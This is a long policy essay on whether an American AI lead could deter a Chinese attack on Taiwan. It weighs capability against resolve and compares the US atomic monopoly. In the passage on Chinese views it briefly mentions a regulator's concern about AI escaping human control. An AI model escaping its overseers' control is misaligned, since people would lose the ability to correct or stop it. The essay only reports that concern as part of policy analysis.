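Beijing might trust stolen secrets more than anything Washington chose to reveal. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, thinks American laboratories probably can't stop China from following their technical progress. But if their security is that poor, China may be able to steal the models too. Better security would protect the American lead but also make that lead harder for Beijing to see. Delaney adds in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology is much harder than tracking its current progress. Chinese analysts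 could know exactly how good an American model was and still misjudge what it would do in a war.

### What Chinese officials and companies say

In its 2019 defence white paper, China's government admitted that the PLA "still lags far behind the world's leading militaries" and warned of "technology surprise". It also expected "intelligent warfare" (often "intelligentized" warfare in PLA writing), in which AI guides weapons, analyses intelligence and helps commanders decide. According to Anthropic, PLA strategists see this as their way to catch up with and eventually surpass the US military. People who see AI as China's opportunity may be slow to conclude that it has given the United States a decisive advantage.

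The clearest official reaction to particular American models came on 13 September 2026, when Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the journal of China's internet regulator. Stan (2026) reports in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* that Chen wrote that the models marked a point at which AI was making it much more efficient to find software flaws and develop malware. He said this put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk, but gave no example of an attack. Chen's ministry benefits when foreign threats look serious, and the article appeared 11 days before President Xi Jinping was due to visit the United States. Still, a minister who only wanted to project strength would be unlikely to advertise a weakness in China's infrastructure.

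Reports of what officials think privately are less certain but broadly agree with Chen. NDTV Profit's *China Is Getting More Anxious About Mythos Before Trump Meets Xi* (August 2026) cited unnamed sources who said officials in Beijing saw such models as potential offensive weapons. They said the officials were also drawing up possible responses, including sanctions on American AI companies, in case Washington acted against Chinese ones.

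Few Chinese technology writers openly doubted Anthropic's claims about Mythos, and ChinaTalk described the mood as close to "slightly-grudging esteem". One reason may be that many Chinese programmers already used Claude, although Anthropic doesn't officially offer it in China. Analysts in China at the consulting firm IDC were more worried. Anthropic was letting selected companies use Mythos to find and fix flaws in their systems. Chinese companies used much of the same software but would have to find the flaws themselves, and the analysts thought the resulting gap would be hard to close quickly.

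Chinese observers noticed this American advance and mostly believed in it. They seem to have taken it as a reason to improve their defences and catch up. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company Z.ai, predicted in June that China would have a model as good as Mythos before the end of the year. These reactions were about hacking and access to technology, so they are weak evidence of how Beijing would judge an invasion.

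Chinese executives have been frank about the shortage of computing power. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) quotes the head of Huawei Cloud, who said in 2024 that "nobody will deny" the shortage. The head of DeepSeek called the lack of advanced chips his company's most significant challenge. By contrast, Anthropic says that it is mainly Communist Party officials and state media who call American export controls futile, and it suspects them of trying to influence American policy. The executives have their own motives too. They may complain about chips to get government help, or promise to catch up to attract investors.

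We have much less direct evidence on whether China's leaders expect AGI soon. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick say that what Xi thinks is debatable, and suggest that Beijing may find the excitement overblown, since it seems to be concentrating on uses of AI such as robotics. Delaney believes that influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If the doubters are wrong, an American breakthrough could take Beijing by surprise. These are analysts' inferences, and one official document fits them poorly. In September 2025 China's internet regulator published a safety framework that considered a sudden "leap" in AI's intelligence, according to NDTV's *Explained* (2026). But the regulator's concern was AI escaping human control, and planning for a leap doesn't mean expecting one soon.

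### What could distort the estimate?

Public test scores could make Beijing think the gap is smaller than it is. China Daily's figure of 3 per cent is simple and reassuring. An adviser could also cite an American university. Stanford researchers concluded that the gap between the two countries' top models had "effectively closed", according to Fortune (2026).

Confidence in Chinese industry could have the same effect, and there are better grounds for it. Chinese leaders can count their country's ships, drones and robots, but they can't inspect American software. They can also point to DeepSeek's V4 model, which runs partly on Huawei chips. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Fortune that export controls might eventually "fuel, not foil" China's ambitions by making its chip companies work together. Leaders who trusted in China's factories might be right, unless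 the United States built large numbers of AI-run factories before China did.

If Beijing believes America is in decline, it might also dismiss a US lead as temporary. Since about 2021 Chinese officials have often repeated the slogan "the East is rising and the West is declining". An official who believed this could treat Replicator's missed target as proof that Washington can't turn good technology into weapons.

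Bad news may also fail to reach Xi. The historian Geoffrey Blainey, whom Fearon cites, blamed false optimism about war partly on leaders who surround themselves with yes-men. Xi has removed many of the PLA's top commanders since 2023, which gives the others reason to be careful about what they tell him. Even if each of four levels of command passed on 80 per cent of the American advantage reported to it, Xi would hear of only about 41 per cent.

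But subordinates may also exaggerate American strength. Intelligence chiefs and generals who want bigger budgets have a reason to do so, and since Chen's article, an official who played down American models would be contradicting a minister. Xi also hears and encourages some criticism of his own forces. For years, PLA newspapers have repeated a list of five things that some officers can't do, including judging a situation and making operational decisions.

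Some of Beijing's confidence might also rest on facts Washington doesn't know. ChinaTalk points out that nobody has a high-confidence estimate of how much computing power China has, and that an advanced model would be easier to hide than the secret weapons factories Mao built. If China had such a model, Beijing's lower estimate of the American lead could be correct.

### Doubting the present lead and fearing the next one

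If Beijing underestimated the advantage that AI already gave American forces, it might attack in the belief that it could win. If Beijing expected a decisive US lead sooner than it would actually arrive, it might think it was about to lose its chance to take Taiwan. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick worry that this fear could push it to act sooner.

Beijing could make both mistakes at once, because one concerns the future and the other the present. American companies advertise their models and predict what the next ones will do, while American forces keep many of their capabilities secret. Chinese leaders may therefore see plenty of evidence that a decisive lead is coming and little evidence of what American forces can already do.

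Suppose fielded AI has already cut China's real chance of success from 36 to 20 per cent, and will cut it to 5 per cent within three years. If Beijing hasn't noticed the first change but expects the second, it will think waiting will lower its chance by 31 percentage points, when the true figure is 15. Washington could reduce this error by showing more of what its forces can do now and promising less about the future. But the capabilities safest to show, such as large stocks of drones and missiles, depend least on the highly advanced AI that is supposed to make the lead decisive.

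## Does superior capability outweigh greater resolve?

Chinese leaders who were convinced of an American lead might still attack Taiwan because they cared more about the island than Washington did. The balance of capability compares what two countries' forces can do to each other. The balance of resolve compares the losses and risks each country will accept to prevail in the dispute. China could be much weaker than the United States and still be willing to lose much more for Taiwan.

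### How a stronger country loses

Andrew Mack's *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975) gives the classic explanation, which is that stronger states can lose to weaker ones because they have less at stake. France held Indochina for more than sixty years with a local army of 15,000, but by 1954 nearly 200,000 troops could not keep it. The United States later sent 500,000 troops to Vietnam and had to withdraw. The Vietnamese could not have invaded France or the United States.

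Mack answers that the two sides were fighting different kinds of war. The Vietnamese revolutionaries faced occupation, so they put the war before everything else. France and the United States were not fighting for survival, so their voters and officials weighed the war against other priorities. As casualties and taxes rose, more people at home asked why they should bear them. At the peak in 1968, American troops in Vietnam amounted to less than a quarter of one per cent of the US population. Washington could have sent more, but it was losing the political support to do so.

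The weaker side therefore has to stay in the fight until the stronger side gives up, and battles matter largely through their effect on politics. Only 3 per cent of the French forces in Indochina fought at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, but their defeat ended the French government's ability to continue the war. American commanders could describe the Tet offensive of 1968 as a heavy defeat for their enemy, yet afterwards Washington refused their request for another 200,000 men.

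Mack drew mostly on wars that the weaker side won, so his cases can't show how often the weaker side wins. Ivan Arreguin-Toft (2001) counted wars between very unequal opponents since 1800 and found that the stronger side won about 71 per cent of them, but only 45 per cent of those after 1950. He put more weight on strategy than on resolve, arguing that strong countries tend to lose when the weaker side avoids a direct fight, usually by guerrilla war.

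A fleet invading Taiwan cannot avoid a direct fight. Greater resolve might lead Beijing to accept the loss of the first fleet and build another, but it would not protect either fleet from missiles. In a blockade, willingness to continue for months would matter much more.

Mack's argument also applies to China as the invader. The Taiwanese would face occupation, while Beijing would be the outside power that could choose whether to continue. But the United States would have that choice too, and it could withdraw with its own territory intact.

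### When would an attack pay?

The inequality from the first section, under which Beijing attacks if pV − C exceeds S, shows how much resolve can offset weakness. Rearranged, it gives the lowest chance of success at which an attack is worthwhile:

p > (S + C) ÷ V

V is the value Beijing puts on controlling Taiwan, C is the cost of war, and S is the value of the status quo. The numbers below are illustrative and have no natural unit.

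| Case | V | C | S | Attack pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 100 | 30 | 20 | 0.50 |
| Beijing values Taiwan twice as much | 200 | 30 | 20 | 0.25 |
| Holding off looks like a loss | 100 | 30 | −10 | 0.20 |
| Taiwan worth twice as much, war twice as costly | 200 | 60 | 20 | 0.40 |

Doubling the value Beijing places on taking Taiwan (V) halves the chance of success it needs to justify an attack. A fall in the value it places on not attacking (S) can have a similar effect, for example if Beijing expects to lose Taiwan for good by waiting.

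An American AI lead can directly lower an invasion's chance of success (p) and raise the cost of attempting one (C), but it does not reduce Taiwan's value to the Chinese Communist Party (V). It could even raise V, since Taiwan makes the chips the lead depends on.

In the wargame section's example, a lead cut China's overall chance of success, p, only from 36 to 29 per cent, because Beijing still thought the United States might stay out. With the starting values, an attack is not worthwhile at either chance, so the lead is not needed to deter it. If V is 200, an attack is worthwhile at both, so this reduction in p is not enough to deter it. Without the lead, an attack is worthwhile if V is above about 139. If the lead also raises C from 30 to 40, an attack is worthwhile only if V is above about 207. In that case, the lead prevents a war only if V is between those two numbers.

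A larger effect on p would widen that range greatly. If China's overall chance of success fell to 1 per cent, V would have to be above 6,000 for an attack to be worthwhile. So capability can outweigh very strong resolve, as the advocates claim, provided Beijing is almost certain the United States will fight and doesn't see holding off as worse than losing a war.

### What do past crises show?

Political scientists have used data to study a related question, whether the stronger side in a nuclear crisis usually gets its way. Their results conflict, partly because they count different things.

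Matthew Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, starts from brinkmanship, in which each side lets the risk of nuclear war rise until the other backs down. A country should be willing to run a risk up to

highest acceptable risk = value of winning the dispute ÷ cost of a nuclear war

Suppose the dispute is worth 10 to Washington and 40 to Beijing, and a nuclear war would cost each of them 1,000. Washington will accept up to a 1 per cent risk of war and Beijing up to 4 per cent, so Washington backs down first. Superiority could help Washington by reducing the damage it would suffer. If its cost fell to 500, Washington would accept a 2 per cent risk, still less than Beijing's 4 per cent. To outlast Beijing, it would have to cut the cost to below 250. On this theory, superiority can make up for weaker resolve, but the advantage has to be proportionally larger than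 the difference in stakes.

Kroenig tested the theory on the International Crisis Behavior dataset. He found 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, which gave him 52 observations because he counted each confrontation from both sides. The state with more nuclear warheads was more likely to win, even after he controlled for other differences between the states. But 20 crises is a small sample, and the two observations of each confrontation are not independent.

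In the same issue, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann presented contrary evidence in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013). They studied 210 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state threatened force unless another met a demand for change. Threats by nuclear-armed states succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, compared with about 32 per cent for other states. They argued that nuclear weapons are a poor way to take territory, and that using them would have such serious consequences for the attacker that the target often doesn't believe the threat.

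Kroenig (2013) criticised Sechser and Fuhrmann's data in a debate on the blog Duck of Minerva. In their main results, nuclear weapons, conventional strength and the stakes had no clear effect on whether threats succeeded. In some of the additional tests, weaker states even did better than stronger ones, which Kroenig thought so implausible that the dataset had to be biased. A commenter suggested that weak states might make threats only when the odds favour them. Kroenig replied that Sechser and Fuhrmann had ruled out this explanation themselves, though the blog's editor could not find where.

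Another commenter brought up ancient Athens, whose threat of overwhelming force failed to make the small island of Melos submit. Athens then conquered the island, killed the men and enslaved the women and children.

Later work has weakened the statistical case for superiority. In *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, David Logan (2022) reran Kroenig's tests using measures of nuclear strength other than warhead totals, and superiority was no longer a significant factor in who won. Air University's *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority Brinkmanship Theory* explains one problem with warhead totals: in one year, the United States had 11,232 strategic warheads, but barely half were on missiles or bombers.

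*The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* could reconcile some of these results. It finds that superiority goes with victory when the two arsenals are similar in size, but gives no advantage when they are very unequal. A far weaker state would normally give way before a crisis began. If it doesn't, it probably thinks giving way would threaten its existence, which makes it hard to frighten.

The same process could affect a large AI lead. The lead might deter Beijing from most confrontations with a much stronger United States, but datasets of crises would not capture that deterrence. If Beijing did start a crisis, its leaders would probably think they had no acceptable alternative, and the lead that had deterred them for years might no longer be enough.

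*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) raises a more basic objection to treating crises as repeated trials of the same experiment. It argues that different crises work in different ways, so findings depend on which ones a researcher includes. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) concludes from particular crises that leaders experienced superiority as irrelevant at best, and at worst as a source of dangerous pressure. In at least one crisis, whether nuclear weapons were used depended on one individual's judgement, which no national leader controlled.

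### Deterring is different from coercing

Most of this evidence, including Sechser and Fuhrmann's, concerns compellence, which means making another state change what it is doing. The advocates' claim is about deterrence, which only requires a state to carry on as it is. A Chinese leader can decide not to invade without announcing it or admitting that an American threat played any part, whereas withdrawing troops who had already landed would be a public defeat.

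This finding is therefore weak evidence that an AI lead would fail to deter an invasion. It is stronger evidence that the US would fail if it tried to use that lead to extract concessions, such as the "favorable terms" Anthropic hopes for. A lead could deter an invasion but still not be enough to make Beijing accept American rules on AI.

Beijing would also be practising deterrence. It wants to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan, and Washington can stay out without publicly conceding anything. Both governments therefore have the advantage that usually goes to the side asking only for inaction.

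Kyungwon Suh's *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* (2023) is closer to the Taiwan question because it examines whether the nuclear balance affects who starts a crisis. Suh took his results as a reason to doubt that nuclear superiority brings large benefits. His *Nuclear balance and extended deterrence* examines whether superiority makes a promise to defend an ally more believable. He noted that scholars and officials have long assumed it does but have rarely tested the idea. Taiwan is an even harder case because the United States has not firmly promised to defend it.

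### How much does Beijing care?

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think politics will matter more than AI in Beijing's decision on Taiwan. They write that, in the Party's account of history, China's rise is complete only when Taiwan has joined the mainland, and that the Party has staked its legitimacy on eventually achieving this. They don't demonstrate this claim, but official speeches are consistent with it. At the 2022 Party congress, Xi Jinping called unification a historic mission and refused to renounce force.

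Beijing could make such speeches without being resolved, just as Washington could announce an AI lead it does not have, so they are weak evidence of resolve. Beijing's past behaviour is better evidence, though mixed. China entered the Korean War in 1950 against a far stronger, nuclear-armed opponent. But it has also lived with a self-governing Taiwan since 1949, so the value it puts on control has not yet outweighed the likely losses and risks of an invasion. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick add that youth unemployment, a property slump and doubts about the PLA's readiness give Xi reasons to wait.

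Chinese public opinion is less warlike than the official language suggests. For a study published in 2023, Adam Liu and Xiaojun Li surveyed more than 1,800 people on the mainland and found that 55 per cent supported a full-scale war for unification and about a third opposed it. Respondents may have hidden their opinions, and the public does not choose China's leaders, so the survey shows mainly that Xi would not face unanimous pressure to attack.

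The Party's legitimacy could also make it more cautious. If taking Taiwan would strengthen its claim to rule, losing a war for the island might destroy that claim. Let L be the extra political harm from a defeat, over and above the ordinary costs of war. Beijing then attacks if

pV − C − (1 − p)L > S

With V at 200, C at 30, S at 20 and L at zero, an attack is worthwhile if p exceeds 0.25. If L is 100, the threshold returns to 0.50, where it was when Taiwan was worth half as much. Strong feeling about Taiwan therefore makes China harder to deter only if Chinese leaders think that the Party would gain more from success than it would lose from failure, or that it could blame a defeat on the Americans and survive.

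That makes an AI lead a stronger deterrent, because a lead makes defeat more likely and perhaps more humiliating. But Xi might fear being blamed for losing Taiwan without a fight as much as for losing a war, in which case S would also fall.

### How much does Washington care?

The United States has been deliberately vague about its resolve. President Biden said four times in 2021 and 2022 that American forces would defend Taiwan, and each time officials said that policy had not changed. President Trump has declined to say whether they would, saying in a 2025 interview that people would find out if China attacked. His administration's National Security Strategy of November 2025 made deterring a conflict over Taiwan a priority, but said that the American military could not do this without its allies' help.

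American public support for defending Taiwan depends heavily on what the poll asks. In a 2021 survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, 52 per cent favoured using US troops if China invaded. The next year, 40 per cent favoured sending troops to help Taiwan, but 62 per cent favoured using the navy to stop a blockade. Few respondents were probably thinking of convoy losses as heavy as those in the CSIS games. Polls taken before a war are also poor evidence of support after the US has lost a carrier, and Mack's argument is about what happens as losses mount.

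A policy brief from the Brookings Institution argues in detail that the United States should stay out of a war over Taiwan. It says a war could kill tens or hundreds of thousands on each side and cost the world tens of trillions of dollars, for an island that is not a vital American interest. Even Elbridge Colby, who runs policy at the Pentagon and has long wanted to concentrate American forces on China, told senators that Taiwan was "very important" but not "existential".

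According to the brief, China would gain only modestly from holding Taiwan. Its submarines could reach deep water more easily, and radars and missiles on the island's mountains would extend its reach. But the brief predicts that Japan and South Korea would arm themselves heavily instead of submitting to Beijing, and American ships could still reach most Asian ports by other routes. Losing Taiwan's chips would hurt the United States more. By one industry estimate, though, the United States could be making about 30 per cent of the most advanced chips by 2032. If so, its economic stake in Taiwan would shrink during the same years in which the advocates expect a decisive AI lead to reach the armed forces.

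The brief concludes that Washington should say openly that it will not fight for Taiwan, and should move most of its forces out of Okinawa. Many American officials disagree, but Beijing can also read these arguments, which give a Chinese leader some reason to think that American resolve would fail.

China could be making a serious mistake if it expected the United States to stay out. The brief warns that the United States might find it hard to do so under its current policy, because it has about 500 military trainers on Taiwan and large bases nearby. If Chinese missiles killed Americans on the first day, the United States would have reasons to fight beyond the value it places on Taiwan. China would have to choose between striking the bases, which would probably strengthen American resolve, and sparing them, which would leave American fighters free to attack the Chinese fleet.

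### Could a cheap victory make up for weaker resolve?

The advocates' best reply is that a decisive lead would reduce how much resolve the United States needs. If US forces could save Taiwan quickly and with small losses, few Americans would have to care deeply about it. Mack's theory allows for this. He observed that the small wars of colonial expansion caused little division at home because they ended quickly.

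Daryl Press's *Calculating Credibility* (2005) also supports the reply. Press, who co-wrote the counterforce study discussed earlier, used German records from the 1930s and American and British records from the crises over Berlin and Cuba to study how leaders decide whether to believe an opponent's threats. He found that they looked mainly at whether the opponent could carry out the threat without excessive losses, and whether its interests justified the losses it would take. Its past behaviour mattered little. Nikita Khrushchev set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass, yet American and British officials took Soviet threats more seriously as Soviet nuclear forces grew.

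If Press is right, Beijing will judge American resolve more by how much the United States would lose in a war than by the withdrawal from Afghanistan or presidential speeches. Brookings similarly argues that Washington risked little when it adopted its present policy in 1979, because American forces then dominated the strait. The advocates could say that an AI lead would restore those conditions. That would address Brookings's argument about the losses from a war, but not its argument about Taiwan's limited value.

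How far the lead has to reduce the cost can be worked out roughly. The United States should fight if the value it puts on saving Taiwan is greater than

expected cost of fighting ÷ improvement in Taiwan's chance of survival

In the earlier example, China had a 95 per cent chance of winning if Taiwan fought alone and a 10 per cent chance if the United States intervened, so American intervention improved Taiwan's chance by 85 percentage points. Suppose, again for illustration, that a conventional war would do the United States 50 units of harm, and that there is also a 2 per cent chance of a nuclear war that would do 2,000, which adds 40 to the expected harm.

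| Effect of the lead | Conventional cost | Nuclear risk | Value Washington must put on Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lead | 50 | 40 | 106 |
| China's chance against the US falls to 1% | 50 | 40 | 96 |
| American losses also fall | 20 | 40 | 64 |
| Nuclear risk also disappears | 20 | 0 | 21 |

Making victory more certain barely lowers the value needed, because the United States already expected to win. Saving American ships, aircraft and lives lowers it much more, but the nuclear risk keeps it from falling below about 43, however large the conventional advantage. If the lead made China fear for its nuclear arsenal, and this doubled the chance of nuclear war to 4 per cent, the value needed would return to 106.

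NATO's war over Kosovo in 1999 is probably the best precedent for the view that superior capability can outweigh greater resolve. The United States had little at stake, and President Clinton ruled out a ground invasion at the start. But the United States bombed Serbia for 78 days, until Serbian forces left Kosovo. No allied service member died in combat, which made up for modest US resolve.

Yet the threat of that war had not worked. Slobodan Milošević faced an alliance with vastly better weapons and still refused its terms, perhaps because he expected its members to fall out. The alliance was trying to make him withdraw, which is compellence, so the case does not test deterrence directly. Unlike China, Serbia also had no nuclear weapons and no means of sinking an aircraft carrier.

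The reply is therefore strongest for an invasion that American forces could defeat within days from well-protected bases, without striking far into China. Beijing would also have to expect that defeat before it attacked. The reply is much weaker for a blockade, in which China could keep sinking a few ships a week and wait for the deaths of American sailors to turn voters against the war.

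## What did the US atomic monopoly deter?

From July 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. This monopoly is the closest precedent for the AI lead that the advocates want, because the new weapon was decisive and the Soviet Union knew that only the United States had it. In those four years the Soviet Union did not attack Western Europe, but it tightened its control of Eastern Europe, blockaded West Berlin, refused the terms Washington offered and built its own bomb.

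### How strong was the monopoly?

The US atomic arsenal was small for most of the monopoly. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher estimates than Avey's *The Soviet Union versus the United States* (2019), but both show that the arsenal grew slowly at first.

| Year | Bombs (Avey) | Bombs (Gartner) | Total yield in megatons (Avey) | Aircraft able to carry them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
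| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0.04 | One bomber group |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0.18 | About 30–35 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0.26 | About 30–35 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 1.25 | About 30–35 until mid-year |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 4.19 | More than 120 |

Even these numbers overstate what the United States could have done in a war. The bombers were based in New Mexico and needed bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. A crew of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one bomb, and in mid-1948 all the crews together could prepare only two a day, so 50 bombs would have taken 25 days. The figure of 120 aircraft for January 1949 comes from Weapons and Warfare, a history website, and is less certain than the others. More aircraft would also have helped less than it seems, because bombing was inaccurate. When General Curtis LeMay took over the bomber force in late 1948, he ordered a practice attack in which about half of the 303 simulated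 bombs missed by more than three kilometres, too far for a Hiroshima-sized bomb to destroy the target.

In September 1945, when the country had material for one or two bombs, air force planners asked for at least 123 and ideally 466, according to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog. By Avey's figures, the arsenal did not reach that minimum until 1949, the year the monopoly ended. Budget cuts also slowed the buildup of the bomber force. *Atomic Cowboys* (2026) describes plans to reduce military spending from $49 billion in 1946 to $15 billion in 1947.

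The Soviet Union had about 175 divisions, while the British estimated in March 1949 that Western countries could muster about ten against an attack in Europe. Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, reports that an American military committee concluded in May 1949 that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the country. American planners expected to lose most of Western Europe and then retake it in campaigns like those of 1944 and 1945.

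The monopoly therefore provided deterrence by punishment. It raised C, the losses Moscow could expect from a war, but hardly lowered p, the Soviet army's chance of reaching the Atlantic. Advocates of an AI lead mostly have deterrence by denial in mind, so the two cases differ in an important way.

Very few Americans knew how weak the arsenal was. Senator Brien McMahon, who wrote the law governing atomic energy, complained in 1949 that almost nobody knew whether the country had five bombs, 50 or 500, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010). Stalin knew more than most of Congress. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the bomb and spied for Moscow, had helped him learn that the United States had only nine bombs in 1946 and 13 in 1947, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995).

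### What Moscow did

Stalin usually gave way in places his army did not already hold. He asked for an occupation zone in Japan in August 1945, and when President Truman refused, the Soviet military forbade its ships and aircraft to approach the northern island of Hokkaido. Soviet troops stayed in Iran past the agreed withdrawal date in March 1946 but had left by May. In August 1946 Moscow demanded a share in controlling the Turkish Straits, then dropped the demand when Turkey, backed by the United States and Britain, refused. Stalin also told the French and Italian communists to work within coalition governments, at least until 1947.

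In Eastern Europe, where his army was already in place, Stalin conceded very little. Communists rigged the Polish election of January 1947 and seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. Washington protested but was not going to start a war over either country, and Stalin had little reason to think it would.

The boldest Soviet move came in Berlin, where the United States, Britain and France occupied the western half of a city deep inside the Soviet zone. In June 1948 the three countries agreed to set up a West German state and introduced a new currency in their zones. Within days, Soviet forces cut the roads, railways and waterways to West Berlin. Stalin hoped either to force negotiations over Germany as a whole or to make the Western powers leave the city.

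Stalin could have waited for his own bomb, which was on the way, and then faced Washington on more equal terms. Avey argues that waiting looked worse to him than acting, because by then West Germany and its industry would have joined an American-led bloc. In the first section's inequality, S had fallen, as it could for Beijing over Taiwan, and the monopoly raised C, but not enough to offset that fall.

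But Stalin kept the blockade limited. Soviet aircraft did not seriously interfere with the airlift that supplied the city, and Soviet officials kept helping to manage the air routes. They also allowed some legal trade between West Berlin and the surrounding zone. Soviet forces in Germany made no preparations for an early attack. After the airlift succeeded, Stalin ended the blockade in May 1949 without having stopped the creation of West Germany. The atomic monopoly had not prevented the blockade, but it may well have been one reason Stalin kept it limited.

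The design of the blockade also matters for Taiwan. Stalin chose an isolated place and a method that left the Western powers to decide whether to fire first. The airlift spared them that decision. They were lucky that Stalin let the airlift through, because it might have failed if the Soviets had done no more than jam their radars.

### What Stalin was thinking

Stalin took the bomb very seriously in private, though he publicly dismissed it in 1946, telling an interviewer that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves and could not decide a war. Two weeks after Hiroshima, he had set up a special committee under his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, to build a Soviet bomb, and he told his scientists that it would "remove the great danger from us". The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, 20 months behind Stalin's schedule but several years earlier than the CIA had thought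 probable.

Stalin seems to have played down the bomb because he feared blackmail: if he gave way once, Washington might threaten him again. Holloway traces this policy, which Stalin called "tenacity and steadfastness", to a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945. American officials had expected the bomb to make the Soviets more flexible, but found them more stubborn. James Byrnes, the US secretary of state, came round to proposing international control after he realised the bomb was not helping him in negotiations.

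Holloway concludes that the monopoly made Stalin more careful about using force, but also less willing to compromise because he did not want to look weak. This fits the earlier distinction between deterring a state and coercing it, and suggests that a lead can itself make coercion harder.

The evidence for the first effect is thinner than for the second. No known Soviet document shows Stalin weighing an American atomic attack when he made his decisions about Berlin, so Avey relies on what Soviet leaders said about the bomb in general and on whether their behaviour fits his argument. It helps his case that the Soviet leadership approved new air defences, mainly around Moscow, on 30 June 1948. This was six days into the full blockade and before Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a signal. None of those bombers could carry atomic bombs, and Soviet intelligence probably knew it. So Soviet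 caution came before the signal, which seems to have added little.

### Did it prevent an invasion of Western Europe?

If the US atomic monopoly deterred a Soviet attack in Europe, that would be its greatest success. Kulacki (2016), in *Rethinking Nuclear Deterrence*, calls the European record ambiguous because it is hard to prove that American threats kept the peace. Stalin had other reasons to avoid a war. World War II had killed about 27 million Soviet citizens, and American industry could have outproduced Soviet industry. Few senior officials in Washington thought he planned to attack.

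A simple comparison shows why four quiet years prove so little:

strength of the evidence = P(no attack, with the bomb) ÷ P(no attack, without it)

If the bomb cut the chance of a Soviet attack over the whole period from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, it reduced the danger tenfold but raised the chance of peace only from 90 per cent to 99 per cent. Peace was then only 1.1 times as likely with the bomb as without it, so the absence of an attack is almost no evidence that the bomb mattered. If an attack would otherwise have been 60 per cent likely, the ratio would be about 2.5, which is still modest evidence. Anyone who tries to judge an AI lead by whether China invades will face the same difficulty, because we could see a peaceful decade whether the lead deterred China or China was never going to attack.

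The bomb may also have deterred the Soviet Union indirectly. Holloway thinks it gave American leaders the confidence to sign the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949, which promised to defend Western Europe. If so, part of its effect was to strengthen American resolve. According to the earlier figures for Taiwan, resolve matters more than a further improvement in weapons.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States also tried to negotiate from its position of strength. In March 1946, a government committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous atomic plant. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no one country would hold them all if the agreement collapsed.

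Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had chosen to present the American proposal, made it harsher before he took it to the United Nations that June. Under his version, no country could veto punishment of a violator, and the punishment could include atomic attack. The Soviet Union would have to open its resources to a survey at the start, while the United States gave up little until later. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have learned Soviet secrets and then stopped carrying out the plan.

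Moscow proposed instead to ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, which would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check for secret Soviet work. In December ten members of the UN commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) attributes Stalin's refusal to his dislike of limits on Soviet sovereignty and his fear of locking in a disadvantage. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that he and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but doubted that an agreement was possible or even desirable.

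This was a commitment problem, and some rough numbers show what better terms might have changed. Suppose Stalin valued a world without atomic bombs at 100, a Soviet bomb at 60, and the worst case, in which he submitted to inspection and the Americans kept their bombs, at −100. If r is the chance that Washington would keep its promise, he should sign only if

100r − 100(1 − r) > 60

so r would have to exceed 80 per cent. If both sides gave things up in more equal steps, a failure halfway might cost him only 20, and r would have to exceed about 67 per cent. That is a real improvement, but still a great deal of trust to ask of Stalin in 1946.

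Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. By mid-1946 both governments were using the talks largely for propaganda. Stalin had started his crash programme ten months before Baruch spoke and was convinced that only his own bomb could deter the Americans. The original proposal would have been fairer and might have made a Soviet refusal more embarrassing, but it probably would not have stopped that programme. This judgement rests on limited Soviet evidence and a single case.

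Aschenbrenner draws a more optimistic lesson in Situational Awareness. He writes that the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear power in exchange for limits on the spread of weapons, and that American military power underwrote the bargain. But the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty dates from 1968, when the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads and sponsored the treaty alongside the United States. Many weaker states agreed to go without the bomb under this bargain, but the main rival never did. China would be the main rival in the deal Aschenbrenner proposes.

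### Why Washington did not strike

Some Americans wanted to attack before the Soviet Union had a bomb. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy a hostile country's atomic plants before they became a threat. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell thought the West should threaten war to make Moscow accept international control of atomic energy. Calls for war increased after the Soviet test. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace. The following month the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb plants within a week.

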